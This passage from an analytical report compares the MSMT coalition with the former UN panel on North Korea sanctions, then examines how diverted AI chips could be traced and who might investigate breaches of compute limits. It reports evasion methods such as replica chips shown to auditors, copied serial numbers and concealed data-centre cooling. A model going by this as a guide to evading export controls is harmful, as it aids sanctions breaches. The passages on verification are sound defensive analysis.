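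Laos answered the MSMT in detail about the earlier cyber report. Greig (2026), in *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report*, writes that the Laotian government confirmed in July 2026 that 19 of the North Koreans in that report had entered the country in 2018 and 2019. The government said all of them had left by 2025 and denied that several of the companies existed.

The MSMT prints only replies that it considers new and substantive, which is a weakness. A government that had looked for the workers and found none might have only a denial to offer. The notices also went only to governments, so a recruitment agency might not hear of an accusation unless its government passed it on. The Security Council's 2006 standards for panels would have given companies and individuals a right of reply too. Still, the MSMT asked for replies before publication, which the Congo panel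 had failed to do in 2002.

In 2024, some MSMT members gave China most of the cyber report's China-related information, including the identities of the North Korean and Chinese people involved. This gave China time to investigate them, but it isn't the same as letting China respond to a draft.

### How the MSMT compares with the panel

| | North Korea panel | MSMT |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Eight experts, including one Russian and one Chinese | 11 governments that support the sanctions |
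| Intelligence | Whatever governments chose to share | The members' own |
| Speed | About a month in committee, with a risk that a member would block publication | No outside approval needed |
| Range | Most of the sanctions in each main report | One main subject per report |
| Regularity | Two main reports a year | Three reports in two years |
| Right of reply | For states, companies and people under the 2006 standards | Notice to 35 governments before the labour report |
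| Authority | UN mandate | None from the UN |

The MSMT's greatest advantage is its access to intelligence. A member can put its own satellite images into a report, and no Russian or Chinese expert can remove them. But on the UN panel, those experts also had a reason to look for mistakes. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* quotes the view that they gave the panel a "challenge function" that made its agreed conclusions more powerful. Nobody in the MSMT has a similar interest in proving its claims wrong. Contributing private companies can correct some errors, but the members choose which companies to work with.

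38 North also warned that members might "pull their punches" to protect their trade with China, or that the United States might be lenient with Russia during talks over Ukraine. The later reports show little sign of this with China, since they name Chinese traders and say that most of the workers are in China. The cyber report also covers people in Japan and the United States who helped North Korean IT workers, so the members did not leave themselves out entirely. Outsiders cannot judge what the members chose not to publish.

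The MSMT can publish quickly once it has a text. Its cyber report came out on 22 October 2025 and covers events up to that September. But the labour report did not appear until almost 11 months later, and the MSMT can postpone a subject because it has no deadlines. The panel wrote two reports a year, so it would have produced four in the MSMT's first two years, each covering most of the sanctions. The MSMT has not yet devoted a report to coal exports, for example.

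It is less clear how countries outside the group see the MSMT. 38 North expected neutral governments to ignore many of its requests, because extra enforcement costs money and could look like siding with the West. It expected multinational companies to take more notice, since they could lose access to Western banks. The answer from Laos suggests that some neutral governments do respond. Other observers may not distinguish the MSMT from the panel. Greig, of the cybersecurity news site The Record, called the MSMT's cyber report a UN report.

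### Objections to its authority

North Korea rejects the MSMT completely. After the labour report, its foreign ministry called the team a US-backed "ghost group" and its work unlawful interference (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*). The ministry also accused the MSMT of fabricating a report about ordinary economic cooperation and violating the UN Charter (Cho Chae-won, 2026, in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo).

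The legal part of this objection is weak because the Charter does not stop governments from publishing what they know about sanctions breaches. The Security Council's 2017 resolutions also make nearly all of the jobs illegal, whether or not the MSMT has any authority.

Russia had accused even the UN panel of serving Western interests, and 38 North predicted that Russia and China would say the same about the MSMT. China insists that it fully implements the resolutions. Marine Link reported that the American ambassador Dorothy Shea told the Council in 2025 that Chinese authorities were "looking the other way" while companies imported North Korean coal and iron ore. Russia and China also blame the United States and its allies for the tension with North Korea, but that does not rebut evidence that someone broke the sanctions.

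According to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), some other Council members have a milder doubt and appear to feel that the MSMT does not carry the same authority as a body the Council set up. Security Council Report suggested that the MSMT could add members, explain more about how it operates and present its findings at informal Council meetings. New members would probably help most if they came from Africa or South-East Asia, which include several of the host countries but no current MSMT members.

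The MSMT's members largely agree that a UN panel would be better. When they published the cyber report, they urged the Council to restore the panel at its former strength (New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)*). They have also presented their work to diplomats at the UN, including at a January 2026 event where Japan's ambassador said that the MSMT "plays a crucial role" now that the panel is gone (Yamazaki, 2026, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador YAMAZAKI Kazuyuki*).

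### Who acted on the reports

In October 2026 the European Union, Australia and the United States imposed new sanctions over North Korea's overseas workers, hacking and cooperation with Russia. The EU listed three people and four organisations on 12 October. Those listed included Ri Song Jin, a North Korean missile official whom the EU accused of helping Russia use North Korean missiles, and Samolet Group, a Russian property developer (The Brussels Times, *EU targets alleged North Korea-Russia arms trade in expanded sanctions crackdown*, 2026). Ten European countries outside the EU, including Norway, Serbia and Ukraine, later aligned themselves with the decision (The Brussels Times, *European unity tightens as non-EU nations back sanctions on North Korea*, 2026).

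The MSMT's members and the EU said in a joint statement on 28 October that these sanctions "build on detailed reporting" by the MSMT (Global Affairs Canada, *Joint Statement on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea (DPRK) Sanctions*, 2026). North Korea called the statement a "strategic failure" and said pressure would not affect its position as a nuclear weapons state (The Korea Times, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*, 2026).

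The timing and subjects of the sanctions fit the members' claim, but they are weak evidence that the reports made a difference. The United States, Australia and four EU countries belong to the MSMT, so they may have had the evidence long before the reports were published and might have imposed the same sanctions without them.

Action by countries outside the group is stronger evidence that the reports have an effect. After the cyber report, Argentina opened an investigation into a woman who had allegedly helped launder IT workers' earnings, and froze some assets. Pakistan opened a case against a person who had allegedly forged identity documents for the workers. Greig takes both examples from the labour report, which has an annex on actions that followed the MSMT's work. The panel's former coordinator had claimed similar effects for its reports but gave few examples that anyone could check.

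National and EU sanctions also apply in fewer countries than UN sanctions, so a company on the EU's list can still do business in a country that has not adopted that list.

### The 1718 Committee without a panel

The committee still had no chair when Security Council Report wrote its August 2026 forecast. Greece chaired it in 2025, but members did not settle the appointments until May of that year.

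The committee has been slow to decide on new sanctions proposals. According to Marine Link's *US Wants Sanctions on Seven Vessels Over North Korea Exports* (2025), the United States said in November 2025 that it would soon propose sanctions on seven ships that had carried North Korean coal and iron ore to China, a trade that usually earns North Korea $200 million to $400 million a year. The committee received the ships' names in December. According to the Permanent Mission of Australia, ten governments and the EU's diplomatic service complained on 29 May 2026 that the committee still had the names "under consideration". This delay was not unusual, because a single member can hold up a decision for up to nine months.

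In November 2026 the committee amended an existing entry on its list. Members can apparently still agree on routine updates, which do not require Russia or China to accept sanctions on anyone new.

### Private investigators

The evidence on the coal ships came largely from the Open Source Centre. One of its investigators, named in the UN meeting summary as Mr. Byrne, told the Security Council in 2025 that the Centre had followed several ships carrying North Korean coal and iron ore to China and other countries. Satellite images showed the ships loading in North Korea while they broadcast false positions in another country. Shea then announced that the United States would nominate ships identified in this work for UN sanctions.

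The Centre briefed the Council again on 30 April 2026, exactly two years after the panel's mandate expired. The governments that welcomed the briefing named five more ships in their *Joint Statement on DPRK Sanctions Accountability* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026). A private group can get evidence to the 1718 Committee, as the panel did, but it needs a friendly government to make the proposal. It also has no more power than the panel had to make shipowners answer its letters.

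Conflict Armament Research, which had examined the missile that hit Kharkiv, documented four more North Korean missiles in Ukraine in August 2024. One had parts marked 113, which probably stands for 2024 in the North Korean calendar. If so, the missile was built, shipped and fired within about eight months.

Global Rights Compliance, a foundation in The Hague, interviewed 21 North Koreans on building sites in three Russian cities. They described working 12 to 16 hours a day for about $800 a month, of which the state typically took around $600, according to Human Rights Watch's *North Korea's Forced Labor Reaching EU Supply Chains* (2026). In October 2026 the foundation also described Russian firms that disguise jobs as education, and it linked North Korean workers to two companies that support Russia's arms industry (Reddy, *Overseas North Korean workers linked to Russia's military supply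 chain*, 2026).

Twenty-one people are too few to establish average pay for tens of thousands, but their accounts show how the system works, which satellite images can't. The foundation gave workers' testimony to the MSMT, so the accounts are not fully independent confirmation of the MSMT's labour report.

### Did breaches grow because the panel ended?

Some of the figures have risen since April 2024, but none of them offers a clean comparison.

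| Breach | While the panel worked | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Arms for Russia | Shipments began in September 2023 | Up to 9 million rounds in 2024, including the panel's last four months |
| Refined oil | Above the cap every year from 2018; probably two or three times the cap in 2023 | More than 1 million barrels from one Russian terminal between March and October 2024, twice the yearly cap |
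| Workers abroad | More than 100,000 in about 40 countries, according to the panel's last report | 35,600 to 101,280 in at least 17 countries |
| Stolen cryptocurrency | More than $750 million in 2023 | At least $1.19 billion in 2024 and more than $2 billion in 2025 |

The increase in thefts looks the clearest, but it comes from a single theft of $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The United States said in January 2026 that North Korea had stolen another $400 million since the cyber report, which took the 2025 total above $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). Without the Bybit theft, that total would be about $650 million, less than the panel's figure for 2023. The panel's closure also seems unlikely to have caused the increase, because North Korean hackers were already stealing hundreds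 of millions of dollars a year before it closed.

The number of workers may have fallen, although the MSMT's highest estimate is about the same as the panel's. The two bodies may have counted differently, so the smaller number of countries does not show that 23 sent their workers home. The oil figures are also hard to compare. Reports from two governments put declared deliveries for 2024 at only about 60% of the cap. The Open Source Centre and the BBC estimated the much larger total by tracking tankers on 43 visits to a terminal in Russia's far east, and it excludes oil from anywhere else.

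The panel's effect is hard to isolate mainly because Russia and North Korea have become closer allies. The two countries signed a strategic partnership treaty in June 2024, less than two months after the panel closed, and North Korean troops began arriving in Russia that October. In July 2026 the first road bridge between the two countries was nearly complete. Russia's need for ammunition would have increased the arms trade, and probably the related trade in oil and labour, even if the panel had stayed open. A rise in sanctions breaches after April 2024 could therefore be due to the alliance, the loss of the panel or both.

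If Russia closed the panel to avoid scrutiny of the arms trade, as the MSMT says, then the breaches helped cause the closure. The closure could still have made later breaches easier, but showing this would require evidence that does not depend on Russia.

The panel's effect would be best measured in countries with little stake in the alliance, where customs officers and banks might have used its reports. If breaches had doubled in Russia since 2024 but grown by only a tenth in those countries, the smaller increase would be the better guide to that effect. No comparable figures exist for the years before and after 2024, and any such figures would need careful interpretation. North Korea partly reopened its border in August 2023, so trade and travel were likely to increase anyway. With fewer investigators, the number of known breaches could also fall while the real number rose.

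The number of North Koreans working abroad can depend heavily on the host government, as in China. The MSMT estimates that China sent home 10,000 to 20,000 North Korean workers between 2023 and 2025, but that about 10,000 new ones arrived between January 2025 and January 2026. Over the same period, Chinese authorities increased their surveillance of North Korean IT workers after several alleged spying cases, apparently to protect China's own secrets. By July 2025, new IT workers had trouble entering the country.

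The loss of the panel probably did the most harm where a government was willing to enforce the sanctions but lacked information. Russia was not such a government, and another year of reports would probably not have stopped it from buying North Korean arms. A North Korean missile hit Kharkiv in January 2024, while the panel was still investigating those purchases.

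## How diverted AI chips could be traced

No UN measure specifically limits AI chips. Anyone tracing diverted chips in December 2026 would be looking for breaches of national export controls, chiefly American ones. Some of the North Korea panel's methods would also work for chips, such as comparing records from both sides of a sale. But a chip is far easier to hide than a tanker, and its user may be in another country.

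### The rules in December 2026

The US Commerce Department has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. An exporter needs a licence to supply them to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, according to the department's latest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

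Under that rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters now need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. American companies' operations there are exempt if the exporter files reports. Exporters also need a licence if they know that a data centre, wherever it is, will supply a significant amount of compute to companies from China or the other embargoed countries.

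The United States permitted some AI chip sales to China. Nvidia's H200 chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026). In July 2026 a Commerce official told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that China let in the first deliveries case by case in August, but that most of the chips that the United States allowed each buyer had to stay outside the mainland. In November Nvidia said it would stop the sales, although it still had American approval (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

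An investigator would therefore have to check the licence before treating an H200 in Shanghai as evidence of a breach. The department has suspended until 10 January 2027 a rule that would extend its controls to affiliates of the companies on its restricted lists (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026)). Until then, tracing a buyer to a listed parent company might not be enough to show that the sale was illegal.

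### How many chips have reached China

*Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI computing power, estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved enough chips to China to do the work of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI compute.

Epoch AI reached these figures in two ways. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or missing. Two companies account for roughly nine tenths of that total. The researchers reduced it to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a middle estimate of 530,000.

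The estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that investigators are assumed to detect. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents actually reached China and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is 600,000. If they detect a tenth, it is 1.5 million, and if they detect 80%, it is under 190,000. Epoch AI's central assumption was about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it says there is not enough evidence to determine the rate.

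The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sold. For 2024, the researchers assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This method's middle estimate was 700,000 chips.

The two results are close but not independent. The same servers may appear in both, first when they leave a legitimate buyer and again when a Chinese dealer offers them for sale. The second method is also partly based on an earlier estimate by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. CNAS had searched three Chinese online marketplaces, found 132 listings for restricted chips and called the data "patchy and likely unreliable". The evidence for large-scale smuggling is strong, but the top of Epoch AI's range is more than five times the bottom.

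The largest case in the database is a New York prosecution of a co-founder of an American server manufacturer, a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker. In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that the three had a company in South-East Asia buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and then sent many of them to China in unmarked boxes.

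The $2.5 billion is the value of what the company bought. The only figure prosecutors give for servers reaching China is at least $510 million, over a few weeks in April and May 2025. Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion went to China. In the terms used for panel reports, the prosecutors' claims are still allegations, and the law presumes the defendants innocent.

Other cases are under way. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged plan to send chips worth millions of dollars through Thailand. In August 2026, Taiwan charged nine people over server exports to China, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro (PBS, *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*, 2026).

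### Chips compared with tankers and missiles

| | Oil tanker | Ballistic missile | AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Visible from space | Fits on a railway wagon | Eight fit in a server that a pallet can carry |
| Identity | A hull number meant to last for life | Markings, construction and dated parts | A serial number and, in some chips, a secret key |
| What its use reveals | Where it docks | Wreckage | Electricity use and heat |
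| When it breaks the rules | If it carries oil above the cap or from an unreported transfer | Whenever North Korea exports it | Depends on the buyer, the place, the user and the licence |
| Source | Many owners and oil suppliers | One state | A few manufacturers |

AI chips are worth far more than fuel for the space they take up. The *Yuk Tung*, the tanker that used another ship's identity, took on about $5.7 million worth of fuel in one transfer. Epoch AI's figures for the New York case work out at about $31,000 a chip, so the same money would buy roughly 180 chips. They would fill 23 servers and fit in one lorry, which no satellite analyst could pick out.

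Chips are easier to trace when they are made than later, because leading AI chips can't be made in a hidden workshop. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors and that only three firms make the fast memory they need. With those companies' cooperation, an investigator could count nearly every chip as it left the factory, which would be a more complete record than the panel ever got from North Korea's oil suppliers.

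### Sales records, customs records and serial numbers

Manufacturers' sales records, which exporters already keep, show who first bought a chip. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's data trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the remainder probably belongs to smaller firms that nobody has yet matched to their purchases, but perhaps a million chips have no known owner. Knowing who owns a chip also does not establish which building it is in.

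A mismatch between two countries' customs records can reveal that chips were shipped onward after their first delivery. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Selling restricted chips is not illegal inside China, so a Chinese importer has less reason to misdescribe a shipment than the exporter does. The gap is a good reason to investigate, but it does not identify any particular shipment, and some of it could come from differences in how the two countries classify or value goods.

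Government purchasing records sometimes name the final user. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. These records are strong evidence, but they cover a tiny number of chips. Private companies probably buy most of the smuggled chips, and they do not have to publish their contracts.

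Another method is to compare the number of chips a company imported with the number it can account for. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at its sites. The remaining chips, roughly 50,000, might be in China, in a warehouse or with another lawful customer. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

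A serial number would help to settle such a case, because if a chip turns up in China, the manufacturer can look up who bought it and ask that buyer to explain. But a printed serial number doesn't prove which chip it is attached to. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a congressional committee cites press reports that smugglers had copied serial numbers onto other servers before an inspection. Investigators could look for the same number in two places, as with the *Yuk Tung*'s false identity number, if someone kept a register of where each chip was. Seven of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such a register.

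### Inspecting a sample

An inspector can check that a chip is in the building, which no sales record can show. Manufacturers and the Commerce Department already make such visits, but they are expensive and the department has few people to do them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) recommends keeping them for high-risk exports. A video tour costs less but is easier to fake.

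Inspectors do not have to check every chip. Suppose that a data centre declares 20,000 chips and 5% of them have gone. Each random check then has a 95% chance of finding a chip where it should be, and the chance that 60 checks all do so is:

**0.95^60 ≈ 0.046**

The inspectors would therefore find at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. The number of checks needed depends heavily on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the site, so 60 checks would work almost as well for 200,000 chips as for 2,000.

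| Share of chips missing | Chance that 60 checks find a gap | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |

The calculation is valid only if the inspectors choose the chips at random from a complete list, after the operator can no longer move any. If the operator chooses the chips, or has time to bring in others from another site, the 95% figure does not apply.

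The figure of 60 checks also assumes that the checks are independent. But a server usually holds eight chips, and a smuggler is likely to take whole servers. An inspector who checked all 64 chips in eight servers would have only about a 34% chance of finding a gap, because that amounts to eight independent checks. For the 60 checks to be independent, the chips need to come from 60 different servers.

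Finally, inspectors must be able to recognise a fake. In the New York case, prosecutors say the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025, and later used some for a Commerce Department inspection. If inspectors spot only half of the fakes they check, 60 checks will reveal a gap 78% of the time, but no number of checks will help if every replica passes. A better test is to switch the server on and make the chip do something a replica cannot.

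A clean result makes it unlikely that 5% or more of the declared chips are missing, but at a site with 20,000 chips, several hundred could still be gone. It provides no information about chips that the operator never declared. A single missing chip does not prove diversion, since it may be away for repair.

### Satellite images and electricity use

Finding undeclared chips means finding the building that houses them. Computing turns electricity into heat, so a large data centre needs cooling equipment that satellites can see. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how this evidence weakens as sites get smaller.

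| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Can satellites pick it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | Usually, if nobody tries to hide it |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Rarely |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No |

The 10-megawatt limit rests largely on one open study, in which a computer program found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better, but no one in the test was trying to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a concealed site could escape notice even with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

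Electricity records have a similar limit, and an investigator needs the power company's help to get them. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills. A 0.1-megawatt data centre is one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

Much of the smuggling seems to fall below these limits. One Chinese dealer told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, which would need about a third of a megawatt. Satellite images also cannot show how chips were obtained, because data centres full of lawfully imported or Chinese-made chips look the same from above as those full of smuggled ones. The images are better suited to checking a limit on the size of data centres than to tracing a diverted shipment.

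### Insiders

People who work in the trade can explain what is missing from the records, including who knew the stated buyer was false. According to Allen, journalists from The Information interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks in mid-2024, and each network provided evidence of sales worth more than $100 million. The New York prosecutors had the defendants' encrypted messages, which a UN panel could not have obtained without a government's help.

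Informants' claims need to be checked as carefully as those of the defectors who spoke to the Angola panel. A dealer may exaggerate sales to attract customers, and a dismissed engineer may want revenge. A good informant supplies something to check, such as an invoice, a photograph with a legible serial number or a warehouse address. Five of the eight proposed agreements include protection for whistleblowers, though it would do little to protect an engineer whose own government had ordered the smuggling. Small sites also employ fewer people who might become informants.

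### Making the chip prove where it is

In location verification, a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends a random number to the chip. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server, because no signal travels faster than light.

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. It has to go there and back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 kilometres between the two ends. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 5 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the round trip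 would take about 17 milliseconds.

The test can prove that a chip is near Singapore but not that it is in China. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds might come from Hong Kong or from a nearby chip with a slow connection. Using servers in several cities would narrow down the location, but only a fast reply is conclusive. A missing reply is also ambiguous, because the chip may have failed or be in a warehouse. The method also fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because another machine near the server could then reply in its place.

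Avellar lists this among the methods the United States could introduce within about a year, at fairly low cost, because some chips can already sign such messages. Avellar suggests using it as a first check and sending inspectors when a result looks wrong. The North Korea panel's nearest equivalent was AIS, the ships' tracking signal. AIS is easier to fake because a crew can type in a false position, whereas a chip cannot appear closer than it is because its messages cannot travel faster than light.

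### Chips that never cross a border

A Chinese company can rent time on a chip in Malaysia over the internet instead of smuggling one into China. The chip stays where its owner declared it, so a check of its serial number, an inspection and a location test would all find nothing wrong.

Epoch AI left remote access to chips out of its smuggling estimate because American rules generally allowed it in April 2026. The November rule now requires a licence above a set threshold of compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

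That is less than a tenth of the smallest site that satellites reliably detect. Evidence of a breach would have to come from contracts, bills and the data centre's own logs. An investigator would also have to add up use across data centres that work as one system, and find out who ultimately owned the customer. The rule also covers later changes of use, so a lawful sale can become a violation without anyone moving the chip. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, are exempt, so the investigator may need to know what the chips were computing.

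Here a private cloud company holds nearly all the evidence, much as banks and insurers did in the *Yuk Tung* case. It can compare customers' company records with their stated business, but a customer using a convincing front company may pass this check.

### Does counting chips measure AI capability?

Governments restrict chips mainly to limit what others can do with AI, but access to chips is only loosely linked to AI capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that the AI developer Anthropic had trained most of the models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations, including some among the most capable in the world at the time. Outsiders had usually guessed too high. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better methods had contributed more to recent progress than extra compute.

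This is a serious problem for limits on training. Two of the proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten examined would ban training runs above 10^27 operations, ten times the level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under. If an H100 manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is about 40% of its rated speed for this kind of work, the number needed to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days is:

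**10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 million seconds) ≈ 32,000 chips**

Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggled compute is about 20 times that, but spread among many buyers. A site with 10,000 chips could do the same work in under ten months. If better methods cut the operations needed to a tenth, 1,000 chips could do it in the same time, and they would probably go unnoticed in satellite images.

Some of the work that improves a model also falls outside the usual compute count. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that the first stage of training once used 90–99% of the total, but developers now also use a lot of compute on later stages and on generating training data. New methods can also take little compute to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that developing FlashAttention, a widely used way of speeding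 up training, took about 6 × 10^20 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of 10^26.

Compute still matters. Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need it to test new methods as well as to train the final model. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived a direct link between growth in compute and in the length of task that AI can complete. Their model assumes, and so cannot prove, that methods improve only as spending on compute grows, but it shows how a shortage of chips could slow progress in both methods and task length.

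Running a finished model also takes chips. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, no model could complete a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it was allowed at least 30 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes (*Frontier AI Trends Report*). A country with few chips might copy or train a strong model but be unable to run many copies of it at once.

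A chip count is therefore a poor guide to how capable one model is, but a better guide to how much AI work a country or company can do. Developers have more direct measures of a model's capability. Kaplan's article discusses pacing AI development by "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Only the developer can measure this, but manufacturers, customs offices and power companies all have evidence of chips.

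## Who should investigate breaches of limits on AI computing power

Manufacturers, customs offices and power companies hold much of the evidence about AI chips. The investigator who collects it may one day have to accuse the United States or China of a breach, and both countries have a veto in the Security Council.

Researchers have written far more about how to detect a breach than about who should investigate one. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, divide an international AI agreement into rules, institutions and technical mechanisms, and cover only the mechanisms. Several proposals model institutions on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) comes closest to the panels' experience, warning that states with Security Council vetoes can shield themselves or their allies. No published work seems to compare the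 UN's expert panels with AI monitoring directly. Any lessons for AI are therefore untested inferences from the panels' record.

### Three kinds of investigator

A panel would first need a Council resolution limiting compute, and the United States and China would both have to let it pass. The experts would then write to chipmakers and cloud companies, much as the North Korea panel wrote to shipowners and insurers. Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips, but it is not a UN member, and China would probably object if the panel dealt directly with Taiwan's government.

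A coalition could work like the MSMT, the 11 governments that now monitor the North Korea sanctions. For chips, the natural members are the supplier countries. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, lists the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies. Each government could use its own laws to make those companies hand over records. Green and colleagues suggested another version in 2024, in which an office in a neutral country, without American staff, could collate reports on North Korea and a friendly state could pass them to the Council.

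The most detailed plan for a treaty body comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require parties to declare every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. A Coalition Technical Body would keep the register, which parties would update every 90 days. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its initial members, would sit above the technical body.

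Belfield proposes an International AI Agency and a Secure Chips Agreement. The agency would set safety standards and check whether states met them. Members of the agreement would not export large quantities of the best chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. This penalty could work quickly because chips go out of date within a few years, so a country can't rely on a stockpile for long.

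Any of these investigators could also use the reporting system described in *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board. A developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the cloud company would check the notice before renting out the chips. This works only if the developer rents its chips from a cloud company. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies a similar problem with copying financial regulation, which relies on banks as intermediaries, because some AI developers own their chips.

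### An undeclared data centre

Suppose the United States and China have both accepted a limit on compute. An engineer tells a foreign government that one of the two countries is running the equivalent of 10,000 H100s at an undeclared site, in an underground hall beside a power station. Sales records show that a buyer can't account for about that many chips. Satellite images show new power lines but no cooling towers, perhaps because the operator pumps the heat into a river. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists building underground, hiding the cooling and putting the data centre in a power plant as methods of concealment.

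The site would be 625 times the size that the draft treaty lets a party leave undeclared. If each chip manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the site could reach the treaty's limit on a training run in:

**10^24 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days**

| | Security Council panel | Coalition | Body in the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can open an inquiry? | The panel | Any member with evidence | Any party can ask for an explanation, but an inspection needs American and Chinese consent |
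| Who must supply evidence? | In practice, nobody | Companies under members' laws | Every party, including the accused |
| Who can suppress the report? | Any committee member, including the accused | Only members | The United States or China, though each still receives all the data |
| Who can end the mandate? | Any permanent member, when it comes up for renewal | Members, by leaving or not paying | Nobody directly, but either power could leave or block the budget |
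| Who would believe the result? | Most states | Members, their allies and many companies | Nearly everyone, if American and Chinese inspectors agreed |

The panel could write to the accused government on the day it heard from the engineer. If that government were the United States or China, it could then stop the panel at almost every step. One of the experts would probably come from that country and could hold up the text. Its diplomats could block publication in the committee, and its ambassador could veto the panel's next renewal, which North Korea had to rely on Russia to do. The other members could still discuss the allegation in the Council, where no single member can keep it off the agenda. The evidence might come out that way, but without a panel's finding to support it.

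A coalition's success would depend on which country it was investigating. If the site were in China, the United States could contribute satellite images and Nvidia's sales records, Taiwan could contribute TSMC's sales records, and the members could publish within weeks, but some governments would not believe them. Aaron Arnold, a former member of the North Korea panel, expected non-Western countries to view monitoring outside the UN "with a great deal of suspicion", according to Voice of America's *US turns to allies to monitor North Korea sanctions* (2024). Voice of America reported later that month that he also thought banks would "certainly make use of" the reports. For reports on chips, the equivalent of the banks would be cloud companies and server makers that fear losing their suppliers.

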